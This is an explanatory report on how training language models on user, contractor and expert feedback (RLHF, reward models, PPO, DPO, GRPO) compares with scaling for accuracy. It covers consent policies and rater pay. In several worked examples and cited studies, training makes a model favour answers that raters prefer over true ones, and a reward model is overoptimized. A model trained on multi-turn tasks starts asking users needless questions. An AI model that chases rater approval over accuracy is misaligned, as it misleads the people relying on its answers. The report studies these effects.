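# Fine-tuning language models on user and expert feedback, and how far it improves accuracy compared with scale

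## What is being compared when feedback is set against scale?

Fine-tuning on feedback trains a language model further to fit people's judgments of its answers. Those people may be users, paid contractors, the developer's own staff, or specialists such as doctors. A developer who wants a better model can also build a larger one, but according to a widely repeated claim, feedback improves accuracy more than size does. Testing that claim requires care because "better" and "larger" can each mean several things.

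### Language models and scale

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. It writes an answer by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. It calculates each prediction using adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually follow in existing text, and adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the developer has a base model, which has learned only to predict text.

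Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and the computation used in training, measured in arithmetic operations. Computation grows with the other two, since a model with more parameters does more arithmetic on every token. The largest version of GPT-3, the base model OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. A machine performing a million billion operations a second would have needed about ten years to train it.

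Developers enlarged all three because doing so improved performance. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) point to a strong relationship in the research literature between training computation and general ability, with gains across many kinds of task. Enlarging only one of the three improves a model less. A model with many parameters is undertrained if it is given too little text, as Davidson and colleagues say of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

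The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes most of the earlier progress in AI to this kind of growth. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, the largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, some 300 times what GPT-3 took. Since January 2025, though, improvements have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation while the model answers.

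### How judgments become training

A base model may continue a question instead of answering it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-3 a short program and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, as if completing an exam paper. This was a plausible continuation of the text but didn't help the person asking. The OpenAI team then trained InstructGPT, a family of models that answered such questions directly.

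The first step was supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learned to imitate these answers by training on them much as it had trained on ordinary text.

Judging answers is quicker than writing them, so the team had the model produce several answers to the same prompt and asked contractors to rank them. Each ranking breaks down into preference comparisons, which are judgments that one answer is better than another. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number instead of text. Training adjusts the reward model to score the preferred answer in each comparison higher than the other. It can then score answers that no person has read.

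In the reinforcement learning step, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). No step checks the answers against an outside source. The reward model may have learned to give lower scores to the kinds of factual errors that raters caught, but it does not penalize those they missed.

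Reinforcement learning can use rewards from automatic checks instead of human opinion. For example, a program can test a piece of code or compare a mathematical result with a known solution. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes a reinforcement learning stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code as well as to be helpful and honest. The recent gains from training after pretraining are therefore only partly evidence about the effect of feedback from people.

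It is also unclear how much feedback can add to what a model knows. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggested that fine-tuning on feedback "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. If that is right, feedback can raise accuracy much more by getting a model to use what it already knows than by adding new knowledge.

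### Accuracy, truthfulness, preference and engagement

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct by a standard that doesn't depend on raters' preferences, such as an answer key. It can be measured only on questions that have right answers, which excludes many requests, such as those for a short story or birthday party ideas.

Truthfulness is similar to accuracy, but the two differ when a model declines to answer. A model that responds to every hard question with "I have no comment" states no falsehoods but gets none of the answers right. Ouyang and colleagues saw a mild version of this. When the prompt allowed that reply, their tuned models tended to give true but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 was more prone to confident falsehoods. Truthfulness also includes avoiding made-up facts, or hallucinations. For tasks such as summarising, Ouyang and colleagues counted any information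 that was not in the source text as made up, even if it was true. They did not try to measure honesty, which would require comparing a model's output with its beliefs.

A comparison records which model's answer a person prefers. Researchers usually summarize the results as a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. They often treat a high win rate as a sign of helpfulness, which is most reasonable when the rater is the person who needed the answer. InstructGPT's raters were contractors, who had to infer from the prompt alone what a customer had wanted.

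Engagement is how often and how long people use a product. It can diverge from all the measures above, since a quick correct answer may shorten a visit. Ouyang and colleagues mention a business customer who wants a model that maximises time on its platform, which the platform's users may not want.

An invented example shows how far preference and accuracy can diverge. Two models answer the same 100 factual questions. Model A writes full, confident prose and gets 70 right, while Model B writes tersely and gets 80 right. When only one of the two answers to a question is right, raters choose it nine times in ten. When both are right or both are wrong, they judge by style and choose Model A seven times in ten.

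| Answers that are right | Questions | Raters choose A | Raters choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Neither | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Only A's | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Only B's | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Model A wins 60% of the comparisons despite giving ten fewer right answers than the other model, and not because the raters were careless. All of A's lead comes from the 70 questions where both models were right or both were wrong. On the other 30, A loses 19 to 11. A reward model trained on these judgments would reward both correctness and A's manner, so the policy could raise its score by improving on either.

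Clinicians' preferences can also differ from their accuracy ratings. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 blind comparisons of answers from 13 models, made by more than 700 clinicians, who also scored the answers for accuracy on a scale from −2 to +2. A score of −1 or lower meant a clinically meaningful fault. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, received such a score in 18.4% of its accuracy ratings, compared with 3.3% for DeepSeek-Chat, which ranked third in preference. The models did not all face the same cases, so these rates can't be used to rank their medical knowledge.

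Several habits of raters help to explain this. Earlier studies reviewed in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that people prefer answers that agree with them and take assertive answers to be more factual than they are, and that automated judges built to mimic people favour longer ones. Length alone can apparently reverse a verdict. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), answers designed to be excellent won 70.3% of human comparisons while they were the longer of the pair, and 43.7% after the researchers replaced their rivals with longer versions. (The longer versions may also have contained more useful analysis, so some of that swing could be deserved.)

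*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) estimated how much each of ten types of error lowered an overall rating. Factual errors lowered it, but much less than a refusal to answer did. People may even choose a false answer over a true but uninformative one. In an experiment in *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), 80 participants made 400 choices between two such answers and took the false one 273 times. A win rate therefore carries some information about accuracy, but it also reflects many other things, in unknown proportion.

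### Fair ways to compare

The most direct test is to train one architecture (the basic design of the model) at several sizes, with and without feedback training, and give every version the same tests. This shows the effect of size without feedback, the effect of feedback at a fixed size, and whether the effect of feedback changes as models grow. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) reports average accuracy over seven standard tests. When prompts contained no worked examples, feedback training lowered this average for small models and raised it for larger ones, a difference that testing a single size would have missed.

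A comparison across model sizes can understate the benefit of scale if the models differ only in parameter count. OpenAI trained every GPT-3 model on the same 300 billion tokens, so comparing the smallest with the largest shows the effect of more parameters and the computation they require, but not of the extra training text a developer might also have added.

Another approach holds training computation equal. Davidson and colleagues use a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. They take the score of a model that has had extra treatment, such as feedback training, and estimate how much computation it would take to train an untreated model of the same family to that score. They then divide this by the computation used to pretrain the treated model. A gain of 5 means that the treatment improved the score as much as five times the computation would have. The gain depends heavily on the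 test. They put InstructGPT's gain above 3,900 on preference but found none on many standard language tests. They add that a very large gain may only mean that more computation does little to improve scores on that test, and that measuring preference favours feedback training because the training optimises for it.

Measuring only computation leaves out human labour, and Davidson and colleagues did not estimate what that labour cost. The omission can be large. In one of their cases, a project on mathematical reasoning, people checked solutions step by step, and their labels were used to train a model to recognise sound reasoning. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this training used about 0.001% of the computation of pretraining, but it also needed 800,000 human labels, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

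An equal-cost comparison would spend the same budget on raters in one case and on hardware and text in the other. This is closest to the choice a developer faces, but it is also the hardest comparison to settle permanently, because costs vary. Specialist raters charge more than general contractors. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, so a budget that includes running costs will favour feedback more strongly for a heavily used product than for a lightly used one.

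### The popular claim and its source

The popular claim that human feedback improves a model's accuracy more than scale does goes back to OpenAI's publications on InstructGPT in early 2022. They reported that people preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The trade outlet AIwire (2022) repeated the hundredfold difference in size on the day of the announcement. By November, Andresen (2022) was urging readers to invest in human feedback rather than bigger models, in *OpenAI's InstructGPT*, an article for the data-labelling company Scale AI. He wrote that RLHF had raised model "performance" far more than increased size had. Scale AI had recruited some of the project's raters and stood to benefit from the advice. "Performance" is also broad enough that a reader could easily take it to mean accuracy.

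Ouyang and colleagues made a narrower claim, that RLHF made models "more helpful to users, more so than a 100x model size increase". They concluded that spending on such training was, for the time being, more cost-effective than spending on larger models, but they limited this conclusion to the mix of language tasks their own customers brought. Most of those customers' prompts had no single correct answer. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of them, and classification and question answering about 18%. For academic language tests, many of which do score correct answers, OpenAI claimed in its announcement only that it had not had to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities.

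## Who gives the feedback, and how is it collected?

The people who judge a model's answers know different things. Users know what they needed when they asked. Contractors can compare several answers side by side but have to guess what the user needed. Doctors and lawyers can spot errors that most users and contractors would miss. The developer's staff read few of the answers, but they write the rules that paid raters follow. OpenAI relied on users, contractors and staff to train InstructGPT, and it published unusually specific numbers for each group.

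### How OpenAI collected feedback for InstructGPT

Most of the prompts came from users of the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers could try out its models. A recurring notice there told them that OpenAI might train on what they entered. Ouyang and colleagues took no prompts from customers' finished products, so the data included nothing from the people who used those products. They accepted at most 200 prompts per user, dropped near-duplicates that opened with the same long passage, and removed personal details from the training prompts. They also split the data by user, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets.

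Customers rarely gave the original GPT-3 direct instructions, so contractors wrote the prompts themselves for the first InstructGPT models. Some prompts were arbitrary tasks, and some were instructions with several worked examples. Others were based on the uses people described when they joined the waiting list for OpenAI's service.

The judgments came from about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. Applicants took a screening test of how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups and how well they recognised harmful answers. Those who passed wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers, with these results:

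| Training stage | Prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | Users and contractors | An example answer |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | Users and contractors | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | Users | Nothing (the reward model scored the answers) |

A contractor who ranks four answers produces six preference comparisons, and one who ranks nine produces 36, so 33,000 rankings yield roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. These provide less information than the same number of separate judgments, because one person made all the comparisons in a ranking at one sitting. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons together as if they were independent, a single pass through the data made the reward model overfit, learning the particular examples at the expense of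 the general pattern. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from each prompt together.

OpenAI's researchers trained the contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. They also decided which aim took priority when aims conflicted, for instance when a user asked for something potentially harmful. The contractors were to put helpfulness first for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

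Even with shared instructions, two contractors chose the same answer only 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. This is the rate expected if every contractor had about an 84% chance of picking the more popular answer in a pair. Researchers on an earlier OpenAI project about summaries agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so low pay or carelessness may not explain the disagreement. The screening test does not seem to have mattered much to agreement either, since a second group of contractors, from the same two suppliers but unscreened, agreed 77.3% of the time.

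The reward model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have. It predicted correctly 72.4% of the time for contractors whose judgments it had been trained on and 69.6% of the time for other contractors. Neither figure measures the factual accuracy of the answers, since two contractors can agree because both overlooked the same wrong date.

### What users reveal

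Users give more feedback than any company could hire people to provide. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had 700 million users in August 2025. Their reactions are also nearly free to collect, because people produce them while using the product. A user may click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, add an emoji, edit a draft before sending it, or write back to complain.

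How well users can judge an answer depends on the task. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can tell within seconds whether it works, and someone who asks for a birthday message is the best judge of whether it sounds right. But someone who asks how two medicines interact usually doesn't know, and may give a wrong answer a good rating. Most users also see only one answer at a time, so a thumbs-up shows that they found the answer acceptable, but not whether the model could have given a better one.

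Praise is rare in any case. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, analysed WildChat, a dataset of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. They had another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, sort users' messages into five types:

| Type of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Retry with feedback | 26.51% |
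| Retry without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise or satisfaction | 1.25% |

Retries with feedback outnumber praise by about 21 to one. But this category includes users who merely clarify or refine their first request, which may not be the fault of the answer. The labels also depend on how GPT-4o classified each message. After the fifth turn of a conversation, retries with feedback make up 83% of user messages. They average 272 characters, compared with 725 for a first request, but a message like "make it shorter and drop the second example" still provides more information than a thumbs-down.

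New requests are harder to interpret, because a user who changes the subject may have got what they wanted or given up. Developers who rely on written reactions therefore learn mainly about failures that users noticed and cared enough to pursue. They cannot tell from these reactions whether an answer nobody questioned was correct or confidently wrong.

### Consent and defaults

Whether a developer may train on these conversations depends largely on settings that few users are likely to check. King and colleagues read the privacy policies that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had in force in May 2025, along with related documents. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some did not. King and colleagues also found that the policies often left out essential information, which limits what outsiders can say about the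 companies' practices.

OpenAI trains on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Opting out applies only to new conversations. Google ties training to a setting called Keep Activity, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in June 2026. In March 2025, the corresponding setting was on by default for adults and off by default for users under 18.

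In August 2025, Anthropic changed its approach and asked users of its model Claude to choose whether to allow training on their chats. Existing users had until October 8 to decide, and after that they had to choose before they could keep using Claude (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user agrees and for 30 days if not. If a user later withdraws permission, Anthropic stops using their chats for future training, but the data remains in models it has already trained (*How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*).

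Meta trains its AI partly on people's interactions with its AI features. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that, as of late 2024, only users in Brazil and Europe could opt out of training, although anyone could keep a conversation out of future training by deleting it. The following April, Meta announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would start training on the questions people in the EU ask its assistant and on adults' public posts. It said that Europeans could object to the use of their public data.

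Rating a response can send the company the conversation as well as the rating. OpenAI may train on the whole conversation attached to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if the user has opted out of training. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. If a Gemini user sends feedback with Keep Activity off, Google also collects the previous 24 hours of chats. This context makes the feedback much more useful, because a thumbs-down alone doesn't show what went wrong. But users who think they are only giving a rating may not expect to share a day's conversations.

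Business customers' data has stronger protection. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to its commercial plans. Conversations from company legal departments and engineering teams therefore probably make up a smaller share of the training data than of actual use. This is a drawback for developers who want accurate answers on professional subjects, and one reason to pay professionals directly for feedback.

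### What paid judgments cost

Many of the people who do this work earn little. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, including raters of search results as well as people who train chatbots. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, which covered a small part of the workforce, so the exact percentages may not hold more widely.

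Workers in five countries who trained AI through the platform Outlier told AlgorithmWatch, in *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, that most of their hours in training and meetings were unpaid. Counting all unpaid work, one worker in Portugal estimated earning around $4 an hour, one in the United States less than $5, and one in Germany $7.

Working conditions affect how well contractors can judge an answer. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Some employers set an expected time for each task, and more than half of the workers with such a target felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. A rater who has a few minutes for a long answer about tax law can judge whether it is clear and looks complete, but will barely have time to look up the rules, so their feedback may improve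 the model's writing more than its accuracy.

Some contractors work from real conversations, which gives them more context than a prompt alone. Google has reviewers, some employed by outside firms, read a portion of its users' chats. They assess whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and write better ones to train its models, but they still cannot ask users what they meant.

Specialists have knowledge that general contractors lack, and they charge for it. Platforms such as Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, place doctors, lawyers and engineers with developers who want them to teach models and grade their answers. In November 2026, *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reported rates of $100 an hour or more for professionals on these platforms. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that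 recruiters had advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys the month before.

If ranking the answers to one prompt takes ten minutes, the 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model would take 5,500 hours. That would cost $82,500 at $15 an hour, $550,000 at $100 and $2.2 million at $400, before any fee to the company that recruits the raters. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between many cheap judgments and far fewer expert ones, and the better choice depends on how much more accurate the experts' feedback makes the model.

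Advertised rates probably overstate what most specialists earn. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in total. That averages a little over $130 each, or about 80 minutes of work at $100 an hour, so many of them must work part-time or for much less. The work can also shrink with little warning. Contractors who analysed videos for Mercor had expected their project to last until December, but some reported pauses and cuts to the hours they had been promised, according to VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. This harms the workers, and when raters leave, the developer loses people who have learned to apply its instructions consistently.

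Rules written by staff take less work in comparison, since a single sentence can affect every judgment that follows. Anthropic gives its models a list of principles, which it calls a constitution, to guide their training and to judge their outputs. One principle in Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* is "Please choose the response that is most respectful of everyone's privacy". The company based the list partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Once a model can apply such a principle, it can compare any number of answers without a human rater. But staff write rules only for the cases they foresee. OpenAI's chat room let contractors raise other cases with the researchers. A model that applies a rule on its own may also apply it badly.

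### Whose preferences the model learns

Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT's behaviour as fitted to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values in general. Users influenced which subjects the model was trained on, but the contractors decided which answers were good. The users were also an unusual group, since they were customers who had sought access to an experimental product and used it in the Playground. More than 96% of the data was in English.

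The second group of contractors, whose judgments were not used in training, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, so the results did not depend entirely on the taste of 40 people. But both groups came from the same suppliers, which makes their agreement weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues called for more work on broader groups of users and on requests where people disagree about the right response.

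Learning directly from users widens the group of people who give feedback but doesn't make it representative. It leaves out people who opt out, most business customers and anyone who doesn't use chatbots. Children are a difficult case, since four of the six companies that King and colleagues examined appeared to include children's chats in their training data. Researchers can also narrow the group after collection. For their own training experiments, Jin and colleagues kept only WildChat users who had a long enough history and had given meaningful feedback.

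Users also want different things. Jin and colleagues had a language model summarise the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. About 60% seemed to want expert-level answers, 24% seemed to want answers a beginner could follow, and the rest showed no clear preference. Half wanted full background, while 36% wanted brevity. Users agreed much more on tone, with 84.5% preferring a serious, professional manner and 4.9% a casual one.

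A reward model that receives only a prompt and an answer cannot distinguish experts from beginners unless the prompt reveals the user's level. If it learns from everyone's pooled choices, it will tend to score expert-level answers higher, and the policy will learn to write them for beginners too. Jin and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving the reward model a summary of each user's past preferences. The model can then score the same answer differently for different people, which makes sense for tone or length but not for whether a statement is true.

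## How does feedback change what a model says?

RLHF uses the collected judgments to change the model's parameters in three steps: supervised fine-tuning, reward model training and reinforcement learning. Each step optimizes a fairly simple formula, and a few numerical examples are enough to explain why the same training can make a model more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others.

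### Imitating example answers

Supervised fine-tuning, like pretraining, makes the tokens of its training text more likely. It does this by reducing a quantity called the loss. Each token in a contractor's example answer adds to the loss the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 and one given 0.1 adds 2.30, so the tokens the model gave low probabilities cause the largest adjustments.

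Ouyang and colleagues trained their model for 16 passes over example answers written by contractors. After the first pass, the model was already getting worse at predicting example answers it had not trained on, but further passes still improved its reward model scores and people's ratings of its answers.

Imitation also gives the model no examples of what to avoid. Comparisons do, because each one includes a worse answer.

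### Learning a score from comparisons

OpenAI made InstructGPT's reward model from a language model with 6 billion parameters. It used the same reward model to train even the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

The training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which only the gap between two scores matters:

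probability that a rater prefers A to B = σ(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 0.5. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(r<sub>preferred</sub> − r<sub>rejected</sub>)

Suppose the reward model scores two answers 1.2 and 0.4. The gap of 0.8 gives a predicted probability of 0.69 that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. If the rater chose that answer, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater chose the other one, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and training changes the scores more.

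A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. OpenAI averaged the loss over the pairs in each ranking so that a ranking of nine answers did not count six times as much as a ranking of four. This also saved computation because the reward model had to process each answer only once.

The scores have no natural zero, because adding 10 to all of them would leave every gap between them unchanged. OpenAI shifted them so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero. Each gap is the logarithm of the odds that a rater will choose the higher-scoring answer over the other. The gaps therefore measure how consistently raters choose, not how serious a fault is. If nine in ten raters reject an answer for its clumsy opening, the reward model should learn a gap of about 2.2. If so many raters miss a wrong drug dose that only six in ten choose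 the correct answer, the gap should be about 0.4.

### Optimizing the policy

During reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own answers and training tries to maximize their average value of

r(y) − β log(p(y) / p<sub>0</sub>(y))

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for answer y, p(y) is the probability that the policy gives that answer, and p<sub>0</sub>(y) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. β sets the penalty's strength. An answer that has become ten times as likely as at the start loses 2.3β from its score, or 0.046 when β is 0.02, the value OpenAI used.

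Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward model were between answers from models that had only imitated examples. The reward model's scores are less trustworthy for answers unlike these, and training the policy too hard to raise its scores eventually makes its answers worse, which researchers call overoptimization. The penalty discourages the policy from moving that far and also helps preserve some variety in its answers.

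OpenAI made the adjustments with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates a batch of answers (512 for InstructGPT), and the reward model scores them. Another model, the value model, predicts the scores. An answer's advantage is its score minus the predicted score, so an answer that scores 1.0 when the value model predicted 0.6 has an advantage of 0.4. PPO makes an answer's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

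A single batch is a small and noisy sample, so PPO limits how much the policy can gain from it. Once a token's probability has moved about 20% in the rewarded direction, moving it further earns no extra reward in the formula. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested this limit on seven simulated robotics tasks in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. On a scale where 0 was the performance of a random policy and 1 the best result on each task, the average score was 0.82 with the limit. It was −0.39 with no limit or penalty, because on one task the policy ended up far worse than random. The KL penalty is still needed alongside the limit, because many small steps in the same direction can still move a policy far from its starting point.

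### What the training aims for

The objective has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation, which builds on earlier work. For a single prompt, the objective is the sum over all possible answers of

p(y) × [r(y) − β log(p(y) / p<sub>0</sub>(y))]

Dividing by β does not change which policy is best. Since r(y)/β is the same as log exp(r(y)/β), the bracket becomes

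−log( p(y) / (p<sub>0</sub>(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) )

The quantities p<sub>0</sub>(y) × exp(r(y)/β) do not generally add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Call their total Z, and divide each of them by it:

q(y) = p<sub>0</sub>(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is now log Z minus the KL divergence between p and q. Z depends only on the starting model and the rewards, so the policy can improve the objective only by reducing the divergence. The divergence is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the ideal policy is q, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

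Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Canberra, the true answer, a probability of 0.60 and Sydney 0.40. Many raters choose Sydney without looking it up, so the reward model scores Sydney 0.8 higher than Canberra. With β at 0.5, Sydney's probability is multiplied by exp(0.8/0.5), or 4.95, which gives 1.98, while Canberra's stays at 0.60. Dividing both by their sum, 2.58, so that they add up to 1 leaves Canberra with a probability of about 0.23.

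The outcome depends on which answer scores higher and on the strength of the penalty:

| β | Canberra's probability if Sydney scores 0.8 higher | If the scores are equal | If Canberra scores 0.8 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.60 | 0.9998 |

Training on feedback makes higher-scoring answers more likely, whether or not they are true, so it can reinforce mistakes as well as correct them. It improves accuracy on a question only if the true answer scores higher than the false one. Raters may prefer the true answer without checking facts, for example because it is clearer. But if they can't tell which answer is true and have no other reason to prefer either, training leaves the probabilities of both unchanged.

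A weak penalty also exaggerates the raters' preferences. A gap of 0.8 means they choose Sydney in only 69% of comparisons, but at a β of 0.1, the ideal policy would answer "Sydney" more than 99.9% of the time.

The formula also supports OpenAI's suggestion that feedback mostly brings out abilities a model already has. It multiplies starting probabilities, so an answer that starts near zero needs a very large reward to become likely. If a true answer starts at one in a million and β is 0.5, its reward has to be 6.9 higher than the alternatives' to reach even odds, which means raters would have to choose it about a thousand times for every time they rejected it. The policy would also rarely produce the answer during training, so the reward model would rarely score it.

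Real training only approximates this ideal. Reflection, which makes the open-weight model Beam, measured how behaviours spread during reinforcement learning. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour becomes more common if the reward favours it, dies out if the reward disfavours it, and otherwise stays about as common as it was after supervised fine-tuning. The log-odds of a behaviour that appears in a share π of answers change at a rate proportional to its reward advantage times π(1 − π). So with the same advantage, a behaviour found in 1% of answers starts to spread about 25 times more slowly than one found in half of them. A related formula that Reflection calibrated on one run predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains.

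A model uses the same parameters to answer different prompts, so a habit it learns on some tasks can spread to others. Reflection trained Beam on tasks in which it had to ask a simulated user for missing information. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, and Reflection had to add penalties to stop it.

### Mixing in pretraining updates

This kind of spillover can cost accuracy. Training on customers' prompts made InstructGPT worse at several standard language tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. Their remedy was to keep pretraining the model during reinforcement learning. They added a third term to the objective,

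γ × the average of log p(x), for passages x from GPT-3's pretraining text

Each update combined two adjustments, one that raised the reward and one that made ordinary text more likely. OpenAI used eight pretraining passages for every answer the policy wrote, and set γ, the weight on the second adjustment, to 27.8.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 64.3 out of 100 without worked examples. Reinforcement learning without the pretraining updates lowered the score to 43.7, and adding the updates raised it to 59.9. The updates helped much less on DROP, which requires simple reasoning about numbers in a passage. There, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the model without the updates scored 13.1, and the model with them scored 15.2. A model that had only imitated example answers scored 15.8, so reinforcement learning was probably not the main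 cause of the drop.

Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well than mixing in pretraining text. When OpenAI raised the penalty's weight, β, to 100 times its usual value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, scores on both tests still didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect skills those prompts seldom require. Mixing in pretraining text made little difference to how much contractors liked the answers.

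### Direct preference optimization

PPO is complicated to run, since it needs a reward model and a value model as well as the policy, which has to write new answers throughout. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on comparisons without most of this. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the formula for the ideal policy in reverse. If a policy is ideal for some set of rewards, its probabilities reveal what those rewards must be:

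r(y) = β log(p(y) / p<sub>0</sub>(y)) + β log Z

A comparison depends only on the gap between two rewards, so the Z terms cancel. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives

loss = −log σ( β log(p(preferred) / p<sub>0</sub>(preferred)) − β log(p(rejected) / p<sub>0</sub>(rejected)) )

We can check the Canberra example by working backwards from the probabilities to the rewards. Sydney's probability rose from 0.40 to 0.77, which implies a reward of 0.33 if we leave out the Z term. Canberra's fell from 0.60 to 0.23, which implies a reward of −0.47. The difference between the two rewards is 0.8, as it should be.

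DPO adjusts the policy directly to reduce this loss, much as in supervised fine-tuning. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with larger adjustments for pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising and holding a dialogue.

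DPO takes less compute but pursues the same objective, so it doesn't protect accuracy any better. If 69% of raters choose Sydney, DPO would also move the policy towards Sydney. It trains on a fixed set of answers, often written by an earlier model, and gets no judgments on what the policy has since begun to write. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes an iterative version in which the updated policy writes new answers and people compare those as well. Both versions need two answers to the same prompt, which ordinary conversations rarely supply. Self-distillation instead learns from users' follow-up messages.

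### Group-relative policy optimization

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps reinforcement learning but drops PPO's value model, which is typically about as large as the policy. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and the group's average reward replaces the value model's estimate. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of 1.7, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.6.

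DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question when training its 7-billion-parameter model. The model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The training used only mathematical questions, so this gain is weak evidence of what users' opinions could achieve.

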